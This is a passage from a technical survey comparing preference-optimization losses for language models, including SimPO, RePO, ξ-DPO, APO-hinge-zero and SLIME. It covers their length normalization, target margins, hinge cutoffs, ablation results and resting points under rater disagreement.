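Length normalization has since been used outside SimPO. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small model, describes DPO training that averages over tokens instead of summing, with β = 5 and no target margin. The report gives the same reason as SimPO for this change, which is that a summed margin grows with the number of tokens, so a difference in length can look like a difference in quality.

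### Length after training

Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability on held-out data to see whether training had taught the models to favour longer responses. The correlation was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. DPO falls in between because its reference model also has a length bias, and subtracting the reference's log-probability removes part of the trained model's bias.

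SimPO's correlation is close to that of the fine-tuned model before preference training, but it is not zero. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) offers a likely reason. In that study, tokens near the end of a response had higher log-probabilities than tokens near the beginning. A long response contains more of these later tokens, which raises its average log-probability. Dividing by length therefore removes the penalty on long responses but can leave them with a mild advantage.

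Length normalization had a less consistent effect on the length of the models' answers. It shortened them by 18% to 21% in three of four comparisons and lengthened them by 6% in the fourth, Mistral-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2. On the same benchmark, SimPO's answers were longer than DPO's in three of the four main set-ups, by as much as 26% for Mistral-Base. Meng and colleagues say SimPO exploits length only minimally. They point to its length-controlled win rates, which were higher than its raw win rates in most set-ups, though not in Mistral-Instruct.

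### The 2024 ablations

Meng and colleagues removed length normalization and the target margin in turn. The models have 7 billion parameters.

| Loss | Mistral-Base: AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Mistral-Base: Arena-Hard | Mistral-Instruct: AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Mistral-Instruct: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5% | 16.6% | 32.1% | 21.0% |
| SimPO without length normalization | 11.9% | 9.4% | 19.1% | 16.3% |
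| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8% | 11.7% | 30.9% | 20.5% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 10.4% | 26.8% | 16.3% |

Length normalization matters more than the target. Without normalization, the models wrote long, repetitive text and did no better than DPO on any of the four measures. Removing the target lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 4.7 points for Mistral-Base, where γ was 1.6, but by only 1.2 points for Mistral-Instruct, where γ was 0.3. The 1.2-point drop is about the size of the benchmark's sampling error. Even with γ = 0, SimPO scored higher than DPO on every measure.

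SimPO's overall advantage over DPO has held up in a later test. In *IRPO*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models with both methods again in four of the original set-ups. SimPO's length-controlled win rates ranged from 21.8% to 50.7%, each within about three points of the 2024 figure, and were 4.1 to 7.4 points higher than DPO's.

Although SimPO's loss has no reference model and no KL penalty, the trained models' KL divergence from the starting model stayed fairly small. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the low learning rate, the varied training data and the robustness of large models, but they concede that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerates. Skills outside the training data suffered. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on GSM8K fell from 68.7% to 50.7% after SimPO. It also fell to 49.8% after DPO, which uses a reference model, so the missing reference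 model is probably not the cause.

### Raising the target

The most informative experiment on γ is a sweep over its values with Mistral-Base. Increasing γ raised the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen response had the higher score, but the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which reflects the quality of the models' own answers, rose at first and then fell. Higher targets also widened the spread of the margins and lowered the average log-probability of the chosen responses. A later section covers the separate causes of that drop in log-probability.

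Meng and colleagues suggest a trade-off between fitting the true differences in reward and keeping the model's probabilities well calibrated, but they did not test this. The gradient weights suggest that the explanation may be simpler. Meng and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimizer that largely cancels the overall size of the gradient, so the relative weights of the pairs matter most. With γ = 0, a pair at a scaled margin of 3.2 gets 8% of the gradient weight of a pair at zero. This rises to 20% with γ = 1.6 and 95% with γ = 6. A very high target therefore gives almost equal weight to pairs the model has and hasn't learned, and training keeps widening all their margins. This is an inference from the formula, and no experiment has separated it from other explanations.

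### A target margin in DPO

Meng and colleagues tested whether a target margin also helps DPO by changing its loss to −log σ(βm − γ), where m is the reference-relative margin. The length-controlled win rate barely changed for Mistral-Base, from 15.1% to 15.2%, and fell from 26.8% to 23.0% for Mistral-Instruct. Adding length normalization to DPO raised the win rate to 21.0% for Mistral-Base, whose training data has a strong length bias, but lowered it to 21.7% for Mistral-Instruct, whose chosen and rejected responses have similar lengths.

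According to the SimPO paper, DPO already has a target for each pair, because the reference model's plain margin, multiplied by β, takes the place of γ in DPO's loss.

The algebra is right, but it does not show that a further constant γ is redundant. Every pair meets the built-in target before training starts. Adding γ changes the loss by setting a target that the model has to improve to reach. This change did not help in the experiment, and the reason is still unknown.

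Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) independently found the same thing in *RainbowPO*. They added the components of several methods to DPO one at a time, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B as judges. The figures are changes in percentage points, averaged over both judges' length-controlled and raw win rates.

| Change | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Length normalization added to DPO | +1.76 |
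| Target margin added to DPO | −0.74 |
| Target margin added to DPO with length normalization | −0.51 |

The drops in performance from the target margin were small enough to be noise, but they grew steadily as γ increased, and no value did better than zero. Length normalization was also the most valuable component of the final method. Removing it lowered the length-controlled win rate from 51.7% to 45.7%.

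These results led Zhao, Winata and colleagues to interpret SimPO's γ as a substitute for a reference model. SimPO is exactly length-normalized DPO with a hypothetical reference model that ranks every pair correctly by the same margin, γ/β nats per token. On this view, adding a target helps SimPO because it has no other reference, but doesn't help DPO, which already has one.

They tested the idea by mixing the imaginary reference with the real one, and in their sweep an intermediate mixture did better than either alone. With length normalization, the mixture reached 47.5% on AlpacaEval 2, against 44.3% for the real reference alone. But SimPO, tuned separately, reached 48.4% in the same paper, so the real reference may add little to a well-chosen constant.

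### How β and γ divide the push

Later work has focused on how hard SimPO is to tune. Jang and colleagues fixed β at 2.5, varied γ between 0.3 and 1.4, and found that the win rate changed a great deal. A full search over three values of β and six of γ took 27 hours on 16 GPUs, compared with 6 hours for a search over three values of β for DPO.

The most detailed analysis comes from Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*. They argue that β does more than scale the margin, because it also acts as a filter on the pairs. The total push on the margin is β · σ(γ − βm). Setting γ aside, as they do, gives these values:

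| β | Model ranks the pair wrongly (m = −0.5) | Equal scores (m = 0) | Model ranks the pair correctly (m = +0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.46 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 4.62 | 2.50 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 9.93 | 5.00 | 0.07 |

Raising β strengthens the push on misranked pairs and weakens it on pairs the model already separates well. At β = 2 the misranked pair gets 2.7 times the push of the correctly ranked one, and at β = 10 it gets almost 150 times as much. A large β therefore brings SimPO closer to a loss that ignores satisfied pairs, although their weight never reaches zero. It also makes wrong labels more harmful, because a mislabelled pair looks like a misranked one and gets the strongest push.

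γ works in the other direction. It flattens the weights, so that well-separated pairs keep more of their influence. The two settings also interact, because raising β at a fixed γ lowers the target per token. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* claims that γ matters more than β for where training settles, on the grounds that γ fixes the point where the weight is 0.5. But that point is at m = γ/β, so β moves it as well. For a single pair with a consistent label, neither setting creates a resting point.

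### Whether γ depends on the data

Fan and colleagues also claim that the right γ depends on the dataset. They distinguish low-gap data, where the chosen and rejected responses have similar scores, from high-gap data. Similar responses share many tokens, and there is no reason for the model to separate the shared parts, so a large target makes less sense for them. To test this, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with three values of γ and had GPT-4 judge the results. The targets per token in the table follow from their settings.

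| Data | β | γ = 6 | γ = 3 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-gap: win rate | 2 | 3.2% | 46.9% | 49.5% |
| Low-gap: target, nats per token | 2 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| High-gap: win rate | 10 | 31.5% | 30.7% | 30.2% |
| High-gap: target, nats per token | 10 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The win rate collapsed at γ = 6 on low-gap data, while γ hardly affected it on high-gap data. But β was five times as large for the high-gap data, so the same γ gave a target margin, γ/β, one fifth as high. The target was 3 nats per token in the run that collapsed and at most 0.6 in all three high-gap runs. A target of 3 requires the tokens of the chosen response to be about 20 times as probable, on average, as those of the rejected one. The collapse may therefore have nothing to do with the type of data. A fair test would hold β fixed or compare runs with equal γ/β.

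The idea that one constant cannot suit every pair has also led to methods that set a separate target for each pair. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) records recent margins and uses them to vary the target across pairs while keeping its average fixed. Jang and colleagues train a classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones and compute each pair's target from its output. With length normalization, their method had a lower length-controlled win rate than a fully tuned SimPO in three of four set-ups, and a higher one in the fourth. Its main benefit is a shorter search, which takes 11 hours.

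### A target without β

The method that Fan and colleagues propose, ξ-DPO, replaces both settings with a target for a ratio. Write c and r for the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected responses. The ratio is

(c − r) / |c + r|.

Both averages are negative, so the ratio lies between −1 and 1. Multiplying both scores by β would not change it. If c is −0.5 and r is −1.04, the ratio is 0.35. The loss is the squared shortfall from a target ξ, which developers choose from the starting model's ratios on the training pairs. For low-gap data, Fan and colleagues set ξ at the 95th percentile, so 5% of the pairs are above the target before training begins. For high-gap data, they use the 99.9th percentile.

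On AlpacaEval 2, ξ-DPO beat SimPO by 1.9 to 3.3 points in length-controlled win rate across four setups. On writing database queries, a task with checkable answers, the two scored almost the same, at 69.0% and 68.7%.

The target is harder to choose than these rules suggest. Fan and colleagues call a dataset low-gap if a strong reward model labelled it and high-gap if a weaker one did, on the theory that a strong labeller can tell similar responses apart. The gaps they measured do not show this difference. The 95th percentile of the ratio was 0.35 for the low-gap Llama-3 data, 0.33 for the high-gap Llama-3 data, and only 0.23 for the high-gap Mistral data.

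The choice of percentile had large effects. On the high-gap Llama-3 data, a target of 0.90 gave a win rate of 47.1%. On the low-gap Llama-3 data, moving from the 95th percentile to the 99.9th cut the win rate from 57.5% to 19.2%, and the model began to repeat itself. Since the starting gaps were similar, the reliability of the labels may matter more than the size of the gaps.

ξ-DPO differs from SimPO most clearly once a pair has passed its target. A plain squared loss would pull the margin back down. To prevent this, Fan and colleagues pass the shortfall through a function called LeakyReLU, which leaves positive values alone and shrinks negative ones almost to zero. They tested the alternatives on the low-gap Llama-3 data. Without the function, the win rate was 21.7%, lower than the 24.0% of the model before preference training. With an ordinary ReLU, which gives pairs above the target a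 gradient of exactly zero, it was 57.2%, nearly the same as the 57.5% with LeakyReLU.

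## Losses that switch a pair off at a set margin

The ReLU version of ξ-DPO gives no gradient to pairs that have passed their target. RePO does the same with a simpler loss. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, kept SimPO's score, the average log-probability per token, and put a hinge on it:

max(0, δ − m),

where m is the margin in nats per token. They call the threshold γ, but it corresponds to γ/β in SimPO, so δ is the clearer symbol. For a pair below the threshold, the gradient is

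−[∇ log π(chosen)/|chosen| − ∇ log π(rejected)/|rejected|].

RePO's loss is zero for any pair whose margin is at least δ. SLiC-HF also uses a hinge and no reference model, but it compares total log-probabilities and adds a supervised term. RePO does neither, so δ is the only setting in its loss.

### RePO as a limit of SimPO

SimPO's loss is log(1 + e^(β(δ − m))), where δ = γ/β is its target margin in nats per token. Dividing the loss by β and letting β go to infinity gives RePO's hinge. The same steps turn DPO's loss into a hinge at the reference model's margin.

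A bound in *Preference Goal Tuning* (2024) shows how close the two are at a given β. The divided logistic loss is never below the hinge and exceeds it by at most (log 2)/β, which is 0.35 at β = 2 and 0.07 at β = 10. The gradient weights converge too:

| Margin relative to the target, nats per token | SimPO, β = 2 | SimPO, β = 10 | SimPO, β = 100 | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 below | 0.65 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1 |
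| 0.1 below | 0.55 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.1 above | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.00005 | 0 |
| 0.3 above | 0.35 | 0.05 | below 10⁻¹² | 0 |

The limit holds only if γ grows in proportion to β. If γ were fixed, the target γ/β would shrink to zero. Wu and colleagues state the result for the gradient without dividing it by β. This gradient contains a factor of β, so it grows without bound for every pair below the threshold, and their proof relies on the Adam optimizer to cancel the factor. Dividing by β first gives the same result without any assumption about the optimizer.

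The experiments are consistent with the algebra. With the target per token held fixed, SimPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose as β increased from 1 to 10 and levelled off close to RePO's.

### Which pairs the threshold removes

In a 467-step run with δ = 0.4, 48% of the pairs were above the threshold at step 200 and 58% at step 400. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model does better by learning from about half of the data.

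The run lasted one epoch, so training used each pair only once. If a pair was above the threshold when its turn came, either the starting model already separated its two responses by enough or updates on other pairs had done so. The hinge therefore determined which pairs the model learned from at all, rather than stopping it from learning a pair too well through repetition.

The choice of threshold strongly affects how well the trained model performs. Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Google's open model Gemma-2-9B with six thresholds from 0 to 1.0. The length-controlled win rate peaked at thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6 and then fell, although the average margin on the training pairs kept rising.

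A smaller threshold removes more pairs, but one passage of the paper mistakenly describes a small threshold as "under-filtering". The appendix also treats δ = 0 as no preference training, although pairs with negative margins still contribute to the loss at that setting. Win rates are probably low at small thresholds because the model learns too little, and they probably decline at large thresholds because training widens the margins of nearly all pairs.

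*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports a similar effect of high targets in SimPO. When Pythia-1B, a small open model, was trained on Reddit summaries, it over-optimized at every γ tested, and larger values made the problem worse.

Wu and colleagues also suggest tracking over-optimization with the average margin, which takes less compute than KL divergence. They found that the curve d(a − b log d) fits the win rate well, where d is the average margin in a batch and a and b are fitted constants. The average margin needs no reference model, but it only covers responses in the training pairs, so a model can change a lot on other text without affecting it.

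In a final experiment, Wu and colleagues changed the threshold steadily during the epoch. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.2 gave better results than a fixed threshold, while changing it from 1.0 to 0.8 or from 0 to 0.2 gave worse ones. They explain that the model benefits from strong updates early and risks overfitting later. A falling threshold also skips more of the late pairs, so part of the benefit may be the same as that of stopping early.

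### How RePO compares with SimPO

RePO and SimPO use the same score, so comparing them comes close to testing the hinge against the logistic loss. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Starting model | SLiC-HF | DPO | SimPO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct | 26.9% | 40.2% | 43.8% | 46.7% |
| Llama-3-Instruct, better-labelled pairs | 33.9% | 48.2% | 55.6% | 57.7% |
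| Mistral-Instruct | 24.1% | 20.3% | 30.2% | 30.4% |
| Gemma-2-Instruct | 65.1% | 70.4% | 72.4% | 73.6% |

RePO leads SimPO by 0.2 to 2.9 points. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* lists standard errors of about 1.4 to 1.5 points for win rates like these. It also reports its own SimPO results of 54.3% on the better-labelled Llama-3 pairs and 70.9% on Gemma 2. The two papers share three authors, yet their SimPO results differ by 1.3 and 1.5 points, which is more than RePO's lead on Gemma 2. RePO and SimPO were not always given matching thresholds either. On the better-labelled Llama-3 pairs, RePO used 0.6 nats per token, while SimPO's standard target in the paper was 0.3.

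RePO scored higher than SimPO in all four set-ups, including on raw win rates and Arena-Hard. It may have a small advantage, or Wu and colleagues may have tuned their own method more carefully. Either way, SimPO's extra push on pairs beyond the target margin doesn't seem necessary for good benchmark scores.

The gap between RePO and SLiC-HF is far larger, at up to 24 points, although both use a hinge. The two methods differ in length normalization, the supervised term and the threshold, and the experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributes. As in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the shape of the loss appears to matter less than what goes into it.

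The most striking difference is in mathematics. SimPO and DPO cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's GSM8K score from 68.7% to about 50%, while RePO left it at 66.5% and SLiC-HF at 66.6%. (The paper's discussion wrongly describes RePO's score as lower than SimPO's.) The hinge, which RePO and SLiC-HF share, may have limited the damage from this dataset, but one run per method is too few to confirm this. RePO had no such advantage on the better-labelled pairs. SimPO, DPO and RePO all improved on the starting model there, and RePO's 69.4% was slightly below SimPO's 71.3% and DPO's 73.0%.

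### RePO++

RePO gives the same weight to every pair below the threshold, whether the model ranks it badly wrong or almost separates it by enough. RePO++ restores SimPO's weighting for these pairs:

log(1 + e^(max(0, β(δ − m)))).

Below the threshold, RePO++ uses SimPO's loss, with gradient weight σ(β(δ − m)). Above it, the loss stays at log 2 ≈ 0.69 and the weight is zero. The weight approaches 1 for badly misranked pairs and falls to 0.5 just below the threshold, so the hardest active pair gets at most twice the weight of the easiest one. RePO++ is therefore still quite close to RePO.

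Wu and colleagues added both cutoffs to SimPO and to DPO. For DPO, the RePO version is the reference-relative hinge found in training libraries.

| Loss | Llama-3, better-labelled pairs | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.2% | 70.4% |
| DPO with RePO's hinge | 50.3% | 73.8% |
| DPO with RePO++ | 50.8% | 71.8% |
| SimPO | 55.6% | 72.4% |
| RePO | 57.7% | 73.6% |
| SimPO with RePO++ | 56.1% | 74.1% |

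The RePO paper reports that RePO++ does best in most cases. But if raw win rates and Arena-Hard are also counted, RePO++ beats RePO's plain hinge in six of twelve comparisons and loses the other six. Both versions beat the original losses in every comparison, which supports having a cutoff more than it supports any particular weighting below it.

### RePO's theoretical claim

Wu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to prefer the hinge. The quantity of interest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 if the model ranks a pair wrongly and 0 otherwise. They correctly show that its convex envelope, the highest convex curve that never rises above it, is a hinge with a threshold of zero and not the logistic loss. For margins m between −a and b, the envelope is max(0, −m)/a, which falls in a straight line from 1 at m = −a to 0 at m = 0 and stays at 0 for larger margins.

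The RePO paper concludes from this that minimizing the hinge also minimizes ranking errors, and that RePO is therefore robust to poor local minima. The first conclusion holds for a single margin that can be set freely, but in training one model produces the margins of thousands of pairs, and a change that helps one pair can hurt another.

Suppose a single parameter t sets the margins of four pairs, three equal to t and the fourth equal to −5t. Any positive t ranks three pairs correctly. But with δ = 1, the average hinge loss is lowest at t = −0.2, where the fourth pair has just reached the threshold and the other three are ranked incorrectly. With δ = 0, as in the theorem, the loss is lowest at t = 0, where every margin is zero and no pair is ranked either way. The logistic loss is also lowest at a negative t, so this failure isn't specific to the hinge.

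A second failure is that minimizing the hinge loss may not yield the correct ranking, even with unlimited data and a model that can give every item any score. Gao and Zhou (2012) proved this in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, and also proved that minimizing the logistic loss does yield the correct ranking under the same conditions. Their counterexample for the hinge loss has three items, and a version of it works for preference pairs. In that version, raters compare responses A, B and C equally often. They prefer B to A 55% of the time, C to B 65% of the time, and C to A 69% of the time. The correct order is C, B, A.

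For any one of these pairs, the hinge loss with δ = 1 is lowest when the majority's choice leads by exactly 1. The three leads cannot all be 1, because C's lead over A is the sum of C's lead over B and B's lead over A.

| Scores of A, B and C | Average hinge loss |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.84 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.77 |

The loss is lowest in the second row, where the model scores A and B equally and so leaves the closest pair unranked. The logistic loss is instead lowest when each lead equals the pair's log-odds, which are 0.20, 0.62 and 0.80. The first two nearly add up to the third, so one set of scores can come close to all three leads and rank every pair correctly.

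The hinge's sharp corner causes this failure, not its flat part. Gao and Zhou show that squaring the hinge, which removes the corner but keeps the zero gradient above the threshold, restores the guarantee. *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power* (2026) compares five pairwise losses and proves that only the squared hinge has both this zero gradient and a weight that grows in proportion to how far a pair falls below the threshold. ξ-DPO with a ReLU applies the same shape to a ratio. Like a large β in SimPO, the growing weight makes wrong labels more harmful.

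These guarantees assume a model that can fit any scores. Mohri and Zhong (2026) drop that assumption in *Mind the Gap* and find a problem for both losses. If two responses are so similar that no model in the class can separate their scores by more than a tiny amount, a model that scores them equally has almost the lowest possible loss, yet it may count as ranking them wrongly. They prove that the standard losses give no useful guarantee for such models unless training demands a margin. This supports having a threshold, but they add that a fixed one forces the model to separate the scores of near-synonyms, so they scale the margin to how far the responses differ in meaning.

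The hinge and logistic losses are both convex in the margin, but the margin is a complicated function of the model's parameters. Neither loss is therefore convex in the parameters, so local minima can't be ruled out for either.

### APO-hinge-zero: a cap for each response

All of these losses limit only the difference between two scores. Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*, limit each score separately. Write s_c and s_r for the changes in the log-probability of the chosen and rejected responses since the reference model. Their loss, APO-hinge-zero, is

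max(0, 1 − βs_c) + max(0, 1 + βs_r).

At β = 0.1, the first term reaches zero when the chosen response has gained 10 nats, and the second reaches zero when the rejected response has lost 10 nats. The table compares this two-term loss with the library hinge loss, max(0, 1 − βm), at the same β.

| Change in chosen, nats | Change in rejected, nats | Margin | Library hinge | Chosen term | Rejected term |
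|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | −5 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −5 | −15 | 10 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| +12 | +2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| −20 | −25 | 5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0 |
| +10 | −10 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the library hinge loss is zero even though the chosen response has become less likely, a problem called likelihood displacement that a later section covers. APO-hinge-zero still pushes the chosen response up in that case. In the fourth row, the library hinge still pushes the rejected response down after its log-probability has fallen by 25 nats, while APO-hinge-zero has stopped. APO-hinge-zero caps each response separately, so a surplus on one cannot make up for a shortfall on the other.

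Separate caps can also be impossible to reach. A short chosen response with a reference log-probability of −6 can gain at most 6 nats, because its probability cannot exceed one. If the cap is higher than that, its term never reaches zero and training keeps pushing its probability up. Training can still meet a cap on the difference by lowering the probability of the rejected response.

Yao and colleagues started from APO-zero, a smooth loss defined as −σ(βs_c) + σ(βs_r). They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small chat model, for three epochs and tested it on the first version of AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model.

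| Loss | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 32.9% | 16.4% |
| APO-zero | 34.0% | 15.7% |
| APO-hinge-zero | 36.0% | 17.1% |
| DPO | 34.4% | 15.0% |
| DPO with a hinge | 34.6% | 16.4% |
| DPO with a truncated logistic loss | 31.1% | 13.9% |

The standard deviation of these win rates is about 1.7 points, so the hinge's 2.0-point lead over APO-zero could easily be noise. Yao and colleagues attribute the gain to pairs switching off. In their account, the easy pairs are those where the longer answer won, and once these stop contributing, the model has to learn something other than length.

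Yao and colleagues' own observations count against this. At β = 0.1 the log-ratios rarely passed the threshold, so few terms can have switched off. Below the threshold, the hinge and APO-zero are nearly the same loss: the hinge's gradient weight is constant, and APO-zero's falls only from 0.25 to 0.20 as a response's log-ratio goes from 0 to the 10-nat threshold. When Yao and colleagues raised β to 1 or more, which lowers the threshold to 1 nat or less, most of the gradient disappeared after a few iterations and the model stopped improving. They did not report results for β between 0.1 and 1.

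The truncated logistic loss in the last row subtracts a constant from DPO's loss and replaces negative results with zero. It resembles RePO++ with DPO's margin, but it did worse than both DPO and no preference training. Yao and colleagues believe that a small model needs the easy pairs to learn basic patterns. The paper does not give the constant, however, and because DPO's loss starts at 0.69 for every pair, a constant of 0.69 or more would switch off every pair at the start of training. The contrast with RePO++ may come from the choice of constant as much as from the model's size.

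Treating the responses separately may also have a drawback. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) compares losses on single responses with losses on differences. They did about equally well with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but losses on differences did better with 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on a general chat dataset. The paper suggests that losses on single responses use some of the model's capacity to change the average score of all responses to a prompt, which doesn't help to rank them. These experiments don't test separate caps directly.

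### SLIME: a cutoff with protected likelihoods

SLIME keeps the cap on the difference and adds other terms to control the individual responses. Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, multiply a hard cutoff by a soft one:

max(0, h − m) · σ(−κ(m − s)).

The first factor is a hinge with threshold h = 1.5. The second factor, v, is a logistic curve that falls from 1 towards 0 around s = 1.0, with steepness κ = 2.5. By the product rule, the gradient weight is v + κ(h − m)v(1 − v) below the threshold and zero above it. The table compares this loss with the earlier ones at the same threshold, with β = 2.5 for those that have a β.

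| Margin | SimPO | RePO | RePO++ | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| 0 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.98 | 1.19 |
| 1.0 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 1.4 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| 1.6 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SLIME's weight has already fallen to 0.22 by the time a pair reaches the threshold, so the final drop to zero is much smaller than in RePO or RePO++. The last updates on a pair are also smaller, which should reduce overshooting.

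The paper defines the margin in two ways. The main text uses the difference in total log-probability, so a pair meets a threshold of 1.5 when the chosen response is only 4.5 times as probable as the rejected one. The appendix uses the difference per token, so the same threshold requires a total difference of 300 nats for two 200-token responses. Most pairs might pass early in training under the main text's definition, but very few would pass at all under the appendix's, given that RePO worked best with a threshold of 0.4 to 0.6.

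Two more terms protect the likelihood of the responses:

- The chosen term is −0.1 · log π(chosen), a supervised term like SLiC-HF's. It has no threshold.
- The rejected term penalizes low probabilities for single tokens of the rejected response. With q for a token's probability, the penalty is 0.1 · [log(1 + e^(−log q − 1.25))]^2.5, averaged over the tokens.

The penalty is about 0.01 for a token with 50% probability, 0.5 at 5%, and 2.1 at 1%. A rejected response usually contains plenty of correct grammar and sound partial reasoning, and the term is meant to stop training from destroying them. If the margin is per token, the upward push from this term balances a downward push of weight 1 when a token's probability is about 2%. A cap on the difference does not set such a floor, because it does not depend on how low the two probabilities are.

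Afanasyev and Iov trained three small models on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, using a third of the data for supervised fine-tuning and the rest for preference training. They tested the models on MT-Bench, in which a language model grades two-turn conversations out of 10, and on Arena-Hard, where they replaced the usual opponent with a weaker one, a 4-billion-parameter chat model.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B: MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | Qwen3-4B: MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | Gemma-3-4B: MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
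|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 4.56 | 7.5% | 5.40 | 32.1% | 4.71 | 7.6% |
| DPO | 4.92 | 11.1% | 5.30 | 39.0% | 5.15 | 11.8% |
| SimPO | 4.22 | 7.6% | 5.72 | 25.8% | 5.03 | 0.7% |
| SLIME | 5.49 | 9.7% | 5.93 | 39.8% | 6.15 | 13.1% |

SLIME has the best MT-Bench score on all three models. On Arena-Hard, DPO beats SLIME on Llama, and SLIME's leads over DPO on the other two models are within the margin of error. The SimPO results are hard to interpret. Afanasyev and Iov used one SimPO setting for all models and reported it only as 0.2. It probably didn't suit Gemma, where SimPO scored 0.7%. They see this collapse as proof that the chosen responses lost probability, but they did not report those probabilities.

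They also removed parts of the loss one at a time on Gemma:

| Loss | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Full SLIME | 6.15 | 13.1% |
| Without the chosen term | 5.21 | 11.1% |
| Without the rejected term | 5.74 | 12.1% |
| Without the soft cutoff | 5.80 | 11.2% |
| Without the hard cutoff | 5.90 | 12.4% |

In this experiment, removing the chosen term, which protects the chosen response's likelihood, hurt performance most, and removing the hard cutoff hurt it least. Without the hard cutoff, the MT-Bench score fell by 0.25 points, less than it did after a minor change to the rejected term. Lowering that term's exponent from 2.5 to 2.0 lowered the score by 0.39 points, but lowering it to 1.5 lowered the score by only 0.29, which suggests that differences of this size are mostly noise. The soft cutoff also fades as the margin grows, so even without the hard cutoff, the loss put little pressure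 on margins to grow far beyond 1.0.

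## Where each loss comes to rest

Even under a logistic loss, a margin can stop growing when raters disagree, because their conflicting labels push it in opposite directions. The margin at which growth stops, called the resting point, depends on the loss. If all the labels agree, some losses have no resting point, and the final margin depends on how long and how fast the model trains.

### When raters disagree

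Suppose a share p of raters, more than half, prefers response A to response B, and let m be A's score minus B's. A label for A adds f(m) to the loss and a label for B adds f(−m), so the average loss on the pair is

p · f(m) + (1 − p) · f(−m).

The resting point is the margin that minimizes this average. For simplicity, we assume that β is 1 and that m can take any value. The algebra is the same for every score, but m is in nats per response in DPO and nats per token in SimPO.

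With the logistic loss, the gradients from the two kinds of label cancel when p · σ(−m) = (1 − p) · σ(m). Solving for m gives the log-odds mentioned earlier, log[p/(1 − p)].

With a hinge loss and a threshold of 1, every label has a weight of one while the margin m is between −1 and 1. The labels for A, a fraction p of the total, push m up and the labels for B push it down, so the net push is upward with a strength of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. Above 1, the labels for A have zero weight and the labels for B push m back down. The margin therefore rests at exactly 1, whatever the size of the majority for A.

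The average of the squared loss (m − 1)² has the derivative 2p(m − 1) + 2(1 − p)(m + 1), which is zero at m = 2p − 1.

SimPO's pushes cancel when p · σ(γ − m) = (1 − p) · σ(γ + m). Writing x for e^m gives a quadratic equation,

(1 − p)e^(−γ) · x² − (2p − 1) · x − p · e^(−γ) = 0,

and the logarithm of its positive root is the resting margin.

| Share preferring A | Logistic | Hinge, δ = 1 | Squared, (m − 1)² | SimPO, γ = 1 |
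|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 1 | 0.40 | 1.43 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1 | 0.98 | 5.59 |
| 100% | none | any margin of 1 or more | 1 | none |

The logistic loss keeps increasing the margin without limit only in the last row, where all the pair's labels agree. In every other row, it settles at a margin that reflects how strongly raters prefer A. The hinge loss always settles at a finite margin, but it discards the strength of the preference. It separates two responses that split raters 51 to 49 as widely as two that split them 99 to 1, although the first split may be little more than chance.

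The squared loss keeps the order of the preferences but compresses the strong ones, so a preference that rises from 90% to 99% adds only 0.18 to the margin. SimPO exaggerates preferences, adding almost all of γ to the log-odds for lopsided pairs. With SimPO's settings for Mistral-Base (β = 2, γ = 1.6), the margin for a pair that splits raters 70 to 30 settles at 0.97 nats per token, above the target of 0.80. Without the target margin, it would settle at 0.42.

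### When each pair has one label

Preference datasets often have only one judgment per pair, in which case only the last row of the table applies. Tang and colleagues argue that losses like the logistic loss behave reasonably in practice because preferences are almost never deterministic. That is true of raters, but a dataset with one label per pair does not record their disagreement.

If two similar pairs have opposite labels, an update on one also changes the margin of the other, so the updates may partly cancel, as they would for a single disputed pair. The amount of cancellation presumably depends on the model. A model that can memorize each pair separately can widen both margins at once.

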